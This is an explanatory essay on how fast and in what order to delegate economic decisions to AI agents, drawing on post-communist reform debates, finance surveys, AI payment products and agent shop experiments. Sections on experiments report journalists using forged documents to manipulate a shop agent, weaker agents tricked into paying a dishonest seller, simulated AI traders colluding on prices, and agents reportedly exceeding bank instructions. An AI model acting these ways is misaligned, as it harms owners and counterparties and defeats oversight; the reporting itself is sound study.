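# How fast, and in what order, to hand economic decisions to AI systems: lessons from post-communist reform

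## What is being handed over, and why compare it with post-communist reform?

Economic authority is the power to make economic decisions that bind other people, such as spending an organisation's money, setting a price, granting a loan, hiring someone or allocating a scarce resource. Firms and public bodies have begun to pass some of this power to AI systems, particularly AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and act on the world with little supervision of each step. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites the example of asking an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. Anyone who gives that instruction leaves the agent to choose the stock and suppliers and to set the prices.

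The shift from central planning to markets is the closest economy-wide precedent for deciding how fast to transfer this authority and which decisions to transfer first. In a centrally planned economy, state officials decide what firms produce and at what price. China began to loosen that system in 1978, the countries of Eastern Europe abandoned it from 1989, and the states of the former Soviet Union followed soon after. Some governments changed nearly everything within a few years and others spread the work over decades, so economists have been able to compare fast and slow reforms.

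### Tasks and authority

An AI system can do a great deal of work without holding any authority. If software reads ten thousand invoices and ranks the suppliers, but a purchasing manager then picks one, the decision is still the manager's. Delegation begins when the system makes that choice itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as both dividing up a job and assigning responsibility and authority, which makes someone accountable for the outcome.

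You can tell little about an AI system's authority from how capable it is. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep computer services running, grades each system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision, regardless of the model's size or fluency. By that measure, a clever diagnostic system that chooses its own queries but can only read data has less authority than a crude controller that can carry out one pre-approved repair.

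Autonomy differs from both capability and authority. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user. It treats autonomy as a choice, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each step. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority, which determines which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, which describes how independently it makes them in practice. For example, an agent that reorders printer paper without supervision has a lot of autonomy but very little authority.

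Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. Such scales mostly record how closely a person is involved. For economic decisions, what the system can commit other people to matters at least as much, and four degrees are enough to describe it.

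| Degree of authority | What the AI system does | What people still decide | Example from a purchasing department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Proposes an option | Whether and how to act | Ranks the suppliers; a buyer places the order |
| Acts after approval | Prepares an action and carries it out once someone agrees | Yes or no, case by case | Drafts the order and sends it when the manager signs |
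| Acts within a mandate | Decides and acts alone inside recorded limits | The limits | Orders parts from listed suppliers up to a fixed sum |
| Sets the rules | Fixes the terms under which other people or systems act | The goal, and when to step in | Decides which suppliers qualify and what each department may spend |

A mandate is the record of what an agent may do for someone, for what purpose, up to what amount, with which counterparties and for how long. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes a system of digital identities for agents, Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission expires automatically at the second time, and Alice remains the accountable owner throughout.

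Setting the rules is the degree of delegation that people most easily overlook, because no single decision has to look large. Tomašev and colleagues point to ride-hailing and logistics, where software already assigns tasks to human workers, sets their performance measures and enforces norms of behaviour. Trumpler and colleagues rank the forms of delegation in supply chains by their influence over the whole system, and they put coordination, the power to distribute and synchronise the work of several decision-makers, above planning and execution. A spending limit caps what one agent can lose, but it does not cap the harm from a bad rule, which affects everyone who works under it.

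Regulators have started to use similar grades. In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued a policy on AI agents, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The policy reserves some decisions for users, requires their authorisation for others, and lets agents make the rest themselves, though users keep the final say even over those. But the final say is of little use to someone who lacks the information to exercise it.

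### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever holds the information and makes the proposals.

A manager might have to sign every purchase that an AI system proposes. The system has compared several hundred offers, but she sees only one, with a paragraph of reasons, and has forty more proposals waiting. She can refuse, but she hasn't studied the alternatives and would be more likely to pick a worse one than a better one, so she signs. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. In their model, it is the best choice for a superior who knows little, as long as her subordinate's aims overlap with her own.

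The model itself is short. The superior learns what the possible projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If she knows, she picks her own favourite, which brings her a gain of *B*. If only he knows, she accepts his favourite, which on average brings her *αB*, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far his choice serves her aims. Her expected payoff is therefore

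*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to find out. Suppose the manager looks properly into one purchase in ten and the system always has something to propose. Then the system's choice stands in nine cases out of ten, although her signature is on all ten. If *α* is 0.8, she still gets 82% of the gain she would have had from studying every purchase herself, before counting the time she saves. That is a good bargain, and it explains why real authority can drift away without anybody objecting. The bargain depends on *α*, however, and Hadfield and Koh stress that with present AI agents nobody can be sure what they are optimising for.

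In the model, overload and urgency are two of the conditions that shift real authority downwards. A system that produces proposals faster than people can read them creates both. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run organisation overloads its managers to some extent, because a subordinate who expects no interference works harder to find good projects. This argument about motivation applies to AI much less well than the argument about information. As Hadfield and Koh observe, developers can, at least in principle, build agents with no inclination to shirk. An overloaded supervisor of such agents would lose control without gaining any extra effort.

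Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, makes that transfer explicitly: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep the formal sign-off. The vendor has also already trained the system towards certain values, and the firm that buys it cannot undo that training. Park compared one of Meta's Llama models before and after such training and found that the trained version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. Some of the real authority over a purchase may therefore lie with a vendor that does not know about the purchase.

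Aghion and Tirole describe a middle course between requiring approval in advance and giving up control, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate goes ahead without asking. The superior can stop the project afterwards, but only at a cost, so she steps in only when the loss from leaving it alone is large. A mandate with a right of review works in much the same way, and the protection it gives depends on the cost of stepping in.

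### Central planning and the three parts of reform

Under central planning, the state owned almost all firms. A planning agency set output targets for the economy, and ministries used these to tell each firm's managers what to make, who would supply their materials and who would take their product. Officials fixed prices, which were used mainly for bookkeeping. A firm that lost money could usually count on the state to cover the loss, which economists call the soft budget constraint.

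The planners held formal authority, but they depended on what factory managers reported. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, recalls the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that the main difficulty of planning was gathering local knowledge, not processing data. A manager who knew his plant's true capacity, and had reason to understate it, had considerable real authority over a plan he had no formal right to set.

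The system was hard to change one piece at a time. Free prices do little good if enterprises never have to cover their costs, and a private owner gains little from a factory whose suppliers and customers a ministry still chooses. Ericson (1991), in *The Classical Soviet-Type Economy*, concluded that the system's features depended on and supported one another, that reformers would have to change them more or less simultaneously, and that step-by-step measures were likely to fail. Economists call two reforms complementary when each works well only if the other is in place.

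Reform had three main parts. *Liberalisation* meant that the state stopped fixing prices and controlling trade, and let enterprises choose what to produce, where to buy and to whom to sell. *Stabilisation* meant bringing inflation and the government's deficit under control. It was urgent because households had often built up money they could not spend in half-empty shops, so prices jumped once the state freed them. Prices then kept rising wherever the state printed money to cover its losses. *Privatisation* meant transferring state enterprises to private owners by selling them to outsiders, letting managers and workers take them over, or handing out shares to the public.

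These three reforms affected economic authority differently. Liberalisation moved particular decisions out of the ministries. Privatisation transferred the right to appoint and dismiss the people who make those decisions. Stabilisation transferred rather little authority, but without it the new prices were too erratic for anyone to decide well.

Accounts of the reforms often leave out a fourth part, legal and institutional reform. It is listed alongside the three parts above in a 1991 paper by Stanley Fischer and Alan Gelb, which according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) best summarises the advice outsiders gave at the time. The IMF (2000) noted with some surprise that the early consensus had included the legal reforms that people later thought advisers had overlooked, and had expected institutional change to take a long time. The quarrel over "shock therapy", the critics' name for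 introducing all the main reforms at once, was mostly about stabilisation, the freeing of prices and trade, and the pace of privatisation.

### Two views of how to reform

Roland (2003), in *Transition*, sorts the participants in that quarrel into two camps. He calls the camp that dominated policy advice in Eastern Europe the "Washington consensus" and its rival the "evolutionary-institutionalist" perspective. He avoids the usual labels, big bang and gradualism, because he thinks they reduce a broad disagreement to a matter of speed.

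The two schools disagree about how uncertain the results of reform were. On the Washington consensus view, planned economies were so wasteful, and the economics of markets so well understood, that reform was sure to bring gains. The evolutionary-institutionalists saw aggregate uncertainty, meaning that reform might turn out very well for the economy as a whole, as in postwar West Germany, or very badly, as in the Weimar Republic. They accepted that some market economies flourish, but doubted that anyone knew which combination of ingredients had made them flourish or how well it would work in other countries.

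Most of the other disagreements about reform follow from this one about how certain the gains are. If the gains are certain, the main danger is political, since opponents may regroup before the work is done. Reformers should then use a brief window of opportunity to do everything at once: break up the old state apparatus, adopt the best available laws, and create a class of new owners who will fight any attempt to reverse the reforms. On this view, making the reforms irreversible is an achievement. But if the gains are uncertain, irreversible reforms can lock a country into a bad result. Evolutionary-institutionalists would therefore rather start with reforms that are likely to succeed and win support for harder ones, keep the ability to reverse what fails, and rely on existing institutions while new ones develop. They accept transitional institutions, which are imperfect but suit present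 conditions and can be replaced by better ones later.

The sharpest disagreement is about partial reform. The Washington consensus holds that reforms depend on each other, which is an overriding reason to do them all together, and that partial reform is a trap because its early winners will block the rest. Roland replies that these two claims are hard to reconcile. If reforms really depend on each other, a half-reformed economy cannot last and must go either forward or back, and people who have gained from the first step have every reason to go forward. This is a fair point, but partial reform can still be a trap, because an arrangement that is bad for the economy can suit the people with the power to preserve it. Roland himself describes Russian owners who grew rich through rapid mass privatisation and then obstructed later reforms.

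Roland warns that his contrast is schematic and that most researchers would not fully recognise themselves in either camp. It also favours the evolutionary-institutionalist view, which he prefers and describes with ten years' hindsight, while he presents the Washington consensus largely as it stood around 1990. Roháč, in *What Are the Lessons from Post-Communist Transitions?*, finds a similar divide but proposes an alternative to both sides that starts from the constraints on reformers. The camps also agree on a good deal. According to Roland, few serious economists dispute the need to liberalise, stabilise and privatise, or the advantages of rapid stabilisation where politics allows it, and the evolutionary-institutionalists ask for only minimum institutions at the start.

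### The reason for the comparison

Post-communist reform and the handover to AI both move economic decisions from one kind of decision-maker to another while the economy keeps running. Poland could not halt its economy during reform, and a hospital cannot stop buying medicines while it tests an AI purchasing agent. In both cases, the people who used to decide know things that their successors do not, and suppliers and customers have built their routines around the old way of deciding. Nobody can test the new arrangement at full scale before adopting it. Someone who is confident of the gains will see delay as waste, while someone who is less sure will give up something to keep the change reversible. The reform record is relevant to that choice because neither fast nor slow reform worked better everywhere, and because China for a time ran plan and market side by side. The comparison is limited,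 however, because the reformers could study working market economies before they began, while people handing decisions to AI have no equivalent to study.

Hardly anyone seems to have applied the economics of post-communist reform to AI directly. Frey comes nearest, but he uses the Soviet collapse to warn that centralised control, whether by a state or by a few large companies, could stifle AI's benefits, not to examine how fast or in what order to delegate decisions. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) uses "shock therapy" only as a label for a pattern in a computer simulation. When cheap AI enters the simulated market, human incomes fall at once while new skills take time to learn, and the number of active human producers drops almost to zero before a new, more specialised group emerges. This result comes from the simulation's assumptions. Hadfield and Koh do ask who should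 make the final decisions in a firm that uses AI agents, and what institutions such agents need, but they work mainly from contract theory and the theory of the firm. The link between the two subjects is therefore mostly an inference, and its strength depends on how closely a manager handing approval of decisions to AI resembles a ministry that stops giving orders to factories.

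## How much economic authority do AI systems hold today?

In late 2026, AI systems advise on many economic decisions but make relatively few of them alone. The global share is hard to estimate. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) note in *The Agentic Economy* that nobody has global firm-level data on the tasks firms delegate to AI or how often people override it. The best figures come from British finance, where regulators ask firms directly. For shopping, the evidence is mostly product announcements, and for research it is one AI company's estimate about itself.

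### Finance

Banks use AI on a large scale but let it make few decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) collects the banks' own figures. JPMorgan Chase signed up 200,000 users for its internal assistant within eight months of releasing it in 2024, and Bank of America reports that more than 90% of its employees use its assistant. Tools like these search documents, draft text and answer questions, and an employee decides what to do with the result.

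In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 75% of firms said they already used AI. They reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses, but described only 2% as fully autonomous.

The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises answers from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents.

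| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Nearest degree of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% | Recommends |
| Need human approval for certain actions | 22% | Between acting after approval and acting within a mandate |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | Acts within a mandate |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | Acts within a wide mandate |

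The shares overlap because one firm can run several kinds of agent, and 2% of 105 firms is only two firms. Comparing this 2% with the earlier 2% doesn't show whether anything has changed since 2024, because the earlier figure was a share of AI uses and the new one is a share of firms.

Much of the authority delegated in the 46% probably has little to do with money. The most widely deployed agents are for coding and office productivity, and an agent that runs a software test within fixed rules doesn't commit the firm to anything. The regulators also asked about trading, starting payments and approving outcomes for customers, and no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for any of them, even counting plans for the coming year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not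 let AI decide trades. Sisodia points out that finance has used algorithms for trading and credit scoring for decades, so this caution seems to be about the newer systems rather than software in general.

A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, gives a much higher figure than the British survey. According to CIO Dive, it found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is 58% of all the firms, against 2% in Britain. The two surveys covered different firms, but I suspect most of the gap comes from different definitions of "autonomy". If an agent that acts within predefined rules counts as autonomous, the British figure is at least 46%.

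Both surveys measure formal authority, and real authority could be much larger. A firm whose staff accept every recommendation would still appear in the first row of the table. The British survey offers some evidence of how well firms can check what they are told. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms say they understand such systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's own assurances. This fits Park's argument that vendors may hold part of the real authority over a firm's decisions.

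There is more disagreement about how much economic authority AI systems hold than about whether it is growing. The FCA's *The Mills Review* (July 2026) describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

### Payments and shopping

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched a digital wallet that lets its agents pay merchants without seeing the user's card details. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the agent can pay only after the user reviews the items and total, chooses a card and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. Wagman's *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) dismisses this as "a faster checkout button, not an agent". That slightly understates the agent's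 role, since the agent puts together the basket and the shopper may never see the alternatives.

OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. For now, the wallet is available only to American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, a small part of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week.

Walmart plans to let customers go further. Its *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026), published on 21 October, introduced Agent Profiles for customers and an Agent Gateway through which outside agents can reach its shops. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that customers will be able to approve each purchase or let an agent buy alone up to a spending limit they set. The second option is a full mandate. When Walmart announced these tools, however, the gateway was about to begin as a trial for companies and developers,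 and the profiles were still up to a month away, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). The announcement is therefore not evidence of how many customers delegate purchases.

Plans for AI commerce should be distinguished from actual use. OpenAI had already tried selling goods inside ChatGPT with a feature called Instant Checkout. Fortune (2026) reports that merchants thought its 4% fee on each sale was too expensive, and that OpenAI shelved the feature earlier in 2026. In June Visa and OpenAI announced a new partnership, with spending limits, approval steps and lists of approved merchants. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) noted that the two companies did not yet know what users would see. They suggested that coding agents might eventually buy computing services by themselves within limits set by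 the user. Such purchases could become common before household shopping by AI does, because the buyer is already a program and the goods are standard.

An AI agent that has its owner's permission also needs the other party to be willing to transact with it. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, and PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes retailers each deciding whether and how to let agents in.

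Banks have been stricter than shops. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab let outside agents read account information but stop them from moving customers' money. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm blocks a double-digit number of unauthorised agent logins each week. That is very few for a large broker, though it counts only the attempts Schwab caught.

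Some AI agents access bank accounts by using the customer's own login. Such an agent can do whatever the customer can do, and the bank has no record of what the customer meant to allow. JPMorgan has blocked some of the services through which customers share their passwords with these agents, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The misbehaviour that prompted the banks' restrictions is much less well established than the restrictions themselves. Axios reported that some agents appeared to have exceeded their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this.

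A customer may want to give an agent a mandate that the bank refuses to honour. In this market at least, the pace of delegation depends on counterparties as well as owners. Who bears the loss when an authorised purchase turns out wrong is still unsettled, so counterparties have a reason to hold back.

### Research and software

The fastest reported change is at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work throughout.

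Whoever chooses which experiments to run also chooses how to spend expensive computing time, so leading research carries some economic authority, even though a person may still decide which projects get money. Anthropic's figure is best read as a measure of real authority over the content of research. It rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, far faster than anything in the evidence from banking or shopping.

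Anthropic is also an unusual employer. Its staff know the system well, can test much of its work by running it, and do not have to persuade an outside bank or retailer to accept it. Elsewhere the change has been slower. In *Guiding the AI disruption to the Good Place* (Lara and Rothschild), the Microsoft economist David Rothschild argues that most of the gains from AI still come from speeding up individual tasks and automating routine ones within procedures designed for people. He thinks the larger gains require firms to redesign those procedures and delegate real authority to agents, and that the main obstacles are institutional.

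### Experiments with shops and markets

Few firms let AI agents run an entire commercial operation, so much of the evidence on how agents behave with that much authority comes from experiments. The best known is *Project Vend* (2025), in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with customers over the office messaging system and asked people to do the physical work. It started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

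Claudius could find suppliers for unusual requests, and it resisted attempts to make it order harmful goods, but it ran the shop badly. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and it gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked. It lost the most on metal cubes, which it bought as a novelty and sold for less than it had paid.

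In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was a mundane procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer.

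Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive, to set targets for the first and keep it disciplined. This small case of one AI system setting the rules for another did not go very well. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. The second agent was built from the same kind of model as the first and seems to have shared the weaknesses it was meant to correct.

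Customers who tried to break the system did more damage. The Wall Street Journal hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025, and the shop lost hundreds of dollars. Journalists talked the agent into giving away nearly all its stock, including a games console, and used forged documents to convince the agents that the board had removed the chief executive.

Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) to study how agents deal with one another. In this simulated market, 100 customer agents looked for goods and services among 300 business agents, and no real money changed hands. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search tool returned the right businesses, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. Many accepted the first reasonable offer, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. Some of the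 weaker models could also be tricked into sending all their payments to a dishonest seller.

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic ran a market with real goods. Claude agents bargained on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. They closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, or about $22 each, and the employees honoured them. People represented by a stronger model got better terms than those represented by a weaker one, who did not notice that they were doing worse. Although the sums were tiny, I find this the most worrying result of the set. An owner will soon dismiss an AI shopkeeper that gives away a games console, but has no reason to take authority back from an agent if the losses are invisible.

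Agents may also do harm when each is doing its job well. According to 凤凰网 and Sisodia, Wharton School researchers simulated AI traders that learned by trial and error and found that the traders could come to manipulate prices together without communicating. A spending limit on each trader would not prevent that.

The models in the first shop and in Microsoft's market are far behind those of late 2026, so their bargaining and bookkeeping do not show the limits of current models. But some of the failures depend less on skill. An agent that cannot check who is giving it orders remains vulnerable to forged documents, even if it keeps good accounts.

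### Common and rare degrees of authority

Recommending is the most common use, at least in British finance, where four in five surveyed firms use agents that way. Acting after approval is also well established, and the first widely promoted payment product works this way. Acting within a mandate is common for routine internal actions but still rare for payments, trades and decisions about customers. Walmart's spending limits could change that for shopping if customers use them and banks cooperate. Only two of 105 firms reported mandates wide enough for an agent to start and finish tasks largely by itself.

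Setting the rules is the degree of authority we know least about. The British survey and the payment products have no category for it because both deal with single actions. The software that manages ride-hailing drivers, an example from Tomašev and colleagues, might never appear in a count of autonomous agents, even though it holds more authority over other people than an agent with a credit card does.

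## Did fast or slow reformers do better?

Delegation to AI is too recent to compare early and late adopters over a decade or more. Economists can compare fast and slow reformers among the countries that gave up central planning, but they still disagree about which did better. The fast reformers of Central Europe did better than most of the slow reformers further east, but China also reformed slowly and grew faster than any of them.

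### Poland, Hungary, Russia and China

Most of the European output figures below come from Havrylyshyn's *Recovery and Growth in Transition* (2001), which reviews 23 statistical studies, and Sieroń's *Fast and Furious vs. Slow and Gentle* (2025), which defends Poland's reforms.

| Country | Prices and trade | State enterprises | Fall in official output | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Freed most prices and opened trade in January 1990 | Privatised slowly | 18% in 1990–91 | Grew from 1992; 22% above its 1989 level in 1999 |
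| Hungary | Loosened controls in steps from 1968; adopted a fuller package in 1995 | Privatised gradually | 19% in 1990–93 | Grew from 1994; back at its 1989 level in 1999 |
| Russia | Freed most prices in January 1992 but failed to control inflation | Privatised most of them within a few years | Almost half, on average, in the group of ex-Soviet countries that includes Russia | No lasting growth until 1999 |
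| China | Freed farming and prices in steps from 1978 | Kept them in state hands until the later 1990s | None | Grew throughout |

Poland had hyperinflation when its first non-communist government took office in 1989. Within months the government freed most prices, made the currency convertible and stopped covering the losses of many state firms. Registered unemployment reached 16.4% in 1993. The official 18% fall in output probably overstates what Poles lost. Planners had counted unwanted goods as output and let factories pile up stocks, and after 1989 statisticians missed many new private firms. Sieroń cites an estimate by Czyżewski, Orłowski and Zieńkowski that the true fall was closer to 7%, and one by Andrew Berg that consumption fell by only about 3% in 1990. Poland's output per person was 63% higher in 2004 than in 1990, and 252% higher by 2024.

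Hungary is the closest comparison, and on official figures it lost almost exactly as much output as Poland. Poland's corrected figure of 7% can't fairly be compared with Hungary's 19%, because nobody has corrected the Hungarian figure in the same way. The two countries differed more in their later growth, with Polish output per person rising from 61% of Hungary's in 1990 to 109% in 2023. This is limited evidence for Poland's approach, since poorer countries have more room to catch up and both countries changed their policies many times in those 33 years.

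Russia freed its prices almost as abruptly as Poland but did not bring inflation under control, and it privatised much faster. Its state also weakened. Popov's *Shock Therapy Versus Gradualism* reports that real spending on "ordinary government", which excludes defence, subsidies, investment and debt payments, fell by about two-thirds in Russia between 1989 and the mid-1990s, while in Poland it grew by about a third. Russia's economy eventually grew, partly because of high energy prices, although Havrylyshyn does not rule out a delayed benefit from the earlier reforms.

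China reformed its farms first. Breaking up the collectives raised rural incomes quickly, and Roland argues that this success built support for harder changes in state industry. Much of the growth came from enterprises owned by townships and villages, which hardly anyone had planned or predicted.

### The case for speed

Sieroń relies mainly on a comparison between regions. By 1995 nearly all Central European and Baltic countries had returned to growth. Of the twelve other former Soviet states, only Armenia and Georgia had, and both were rebounding from civil conflict. Havrylyshyn estimates the total fall in output up to 1998 at about 28% in Central and Southeast Europe, 43% in the Baltic states and 54% in the rest of the former Soviet Union. *The Transition Economies After Ten Years* (Fischer and Sahay, 2000) concluded that faster reform brought a quicker recovery and higher growth. *25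 Years of Transition* (Roaf, Atoyan and colleagues, 2014) also found that countries with bolder and earlier reforms recovered sooner, though starting conditions and outside events played a part.

Slow reform did not reliably protect countries from economic decline. Ukraine put off reform for years, and by 1999 its measured output was 41% of its pre-transition level. Bulgaria and Romania reformed little at first and started to grow early, probably because the state steered cheap credit to favoured firms, but their economies shrank again in 1996–97. Gradualists had wanted a delay so that courts, banks and regulators could develop first, but slow governments made little use of the extra time. Sieroń points out that these institutions improved fastest in the countries that freed their markets fastest.

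The most careful statistical support comes from Sahay, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (1999), in *The Evolution of Output in Transition Economies*. They studied 26 countries and estimated the effects of reform on state and private firms separately. They found that reform explained more of the differences between countries than either starting conditions or inflation and budget policy. According to Havrylyshyn, they also found that reform helped private firms more than it hurt state firms, so they blamed the early losses on incomplete or late reforms. They acknowledge "some fragility" in the results when the model's specification changes.

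Several of these studies come from the International Monetary Fund, which advised many of the governments concerned. David Lipton, who wrote the foreword to Roaf and colleagues' report, had worked on Poland's reforms and was one of the first economists to argue in print for doing everything at once. These connections are reasons to look closely at the studies' methods, though they don't make the findings wrong.

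### The case against speed

Joseph Stiglitz, then chief economist of the World Bank, argued in 1999 that privatisation had failed, and Russia and other countries had not recovered, because reform moved too fast. Roland made a similar argument by comparing the predictions of those who favoured speed with what happened. They had warned that managers would loot state firms unless governments privatised them at once. In Poland and Hungary, which privatised more slowly, many managers instead began to reorganise their firms, partly to attract investors. Looting followed rapid mass privatisation in Russia and the Czech Republic.

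Popov describes three cases that together make it hard to argue that speed decides the outcome, in either direction. Vietnam freed most of its prices and made its currency convertible in 1989, before Poland did, and had no recession. The Baltic states reformed faster than any other part of the former Soviet Union, and their output fell by between 36% and 60%. Uzbekistan, one of the slowest reformers, lost only 18% of its output by 1995 and was growing again the next year. There is a fairly good explanation for Uzbekistan, which had little heavy industry to lose and plenty of cotton to export.

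### How the growth regressions work

Since single cases can support either side, economists turned to regressions, which estimate how far one quantity moves with another when other influences stay the same. The World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development scored each country every year on how far it had freed its prices, opened its trade and let in private business. The scores involve judgement, but nearly all the studies use them. A typical equation is

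*g*ₜ = *a* + *bR*ₜ + *cR*ₜ₋₁ + *dZ*ₜ + *e*ₜ

where *g*ₜ is a country's growth in year *t*, *R*ₜ is its reform score that year, *R*ₜ₋₁ is its score the year before, and *Z*ₜ stands for everything else the researcher includes, such as inflation or war. The last term, *e*ₜ, is whatever the equation fails to explain.

Studies of this kind often find that *b* is negative and *c* is positive and larger in size. Suppose a country raises its score once and keeps it there. In the first year only *R*ₜ is higher, so growth changes by *b*, a loss. From the second year on, both scores are higher, so growth changes by *b* + *c*, a gain.

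Babecký and Havránek (2013), in *Structural Reforms and Economic Growth*, pooled 537 estimates from 60 studies of 26 countries. By their rough calculation, a typical reform lowered growth by about 0.4 percentage points in the short run and raised it by about 0.3 points a year in the long run, so a little over a year of gains made up for the initial loss. Opening foreign trade brought smaller early losses and larger later gains than the average reform. Marginal Revolution's *Do Market Reforms Cause Growth?* (2026) quotes the abstract of a newer study that found a similar pattern in a wider range of countries, not just former communist ones, with some early losses and little immediate gain, then higher growth after several years.

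The estimates behind these averages vary widely. Babetskii and Campos (2007), in *Does Reform Work?*, reviewed 43 studies and found that about a third of the estimates of reform's effect on growth were positive, a third were negative and a third were too imprecise to show either. In Babecký and Havránek's larger collection, the long-run link is positive but weak. The average partial correlation is about 0.15, so reform accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in growth that the other variables don't explain.

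The equation is also poorly suited to measuring the effect of speed because it is linear, which means that half a reform has half the effect of a whole one. This matters when using Babecký and Havránek's figures to compare a government that carries out a whole reform this year with one that does half now and half next year.

| | Whole reform at once | Half now, half next year |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth, year 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
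| Change in growth, year 2 | +0.3 | −0.05 |
| Total after two years | −0.1 | −0.25 |

The slower government eventually loses the same 0.4 points and gets its gains later. It has to do worse, because in the equation half a reform does exactly half the damage. Gradualists think that a large, sudden change does more than twice the damage of a change half its size, because workers and suppliers can adapt to only so much at a time. The regression rules this out by assumption, so its result is not evidence against them.

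Few studies have tested the effect of speed directly. Havrylyshyn names two, which defined speed differently. Sahay and colleagues found that it helped, while Heybey and Murrell found that it did not. Part of the problem is that a country can be "fast" because it started early or because it moved quickly once it started.

### Starting conditions

Countries' starting conditions affected how fast they reformed. Those that had spent fewer years under planning, traded more with the West and were less burdened by useless heavy industry found reform easier and so did more of it. They would probably have had milder recessions however fast they reformed.

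Popov tried to separate the two effects using data from 28 countries, including China and Vietnam. The reform score alone explained 28% of the differences in how output changed between 1989 and 1996. Whether a country had belonged to the Soviet Union and whether it had been through a war together explained 69%, and adding the reform score barely improved the fit. Popov then replaced Soviet membership with direct measures of what each country had inherited, such as oversized defence and industrial sectors and trade at artificial prices. Together with income level and war, these explained over 60% of the differences, and reform again added almost nothing. Eastern Europe reformed more and lost less output than the former Soviet Union, but Popov found no link between reform and output within either region.

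This finding seriously weakens the simple comparison between regions, but it doesn't show that reform made no difference. Popov himself warns against that conclusion, because badly distorted economies were also the ones that reformed least. Distortion and weak reform occurred together so often that 28 countries are too few to tell which did the harm. Sahay and colleagues, using yearly data, estimated that the effect of starting conditions halved every five years and that policy explained most of the gap between Central Europe and the former Soviet states. The two results are partly compatible, because starting conditions could explain most of the initial collapse and policy could explain more of the recovery.

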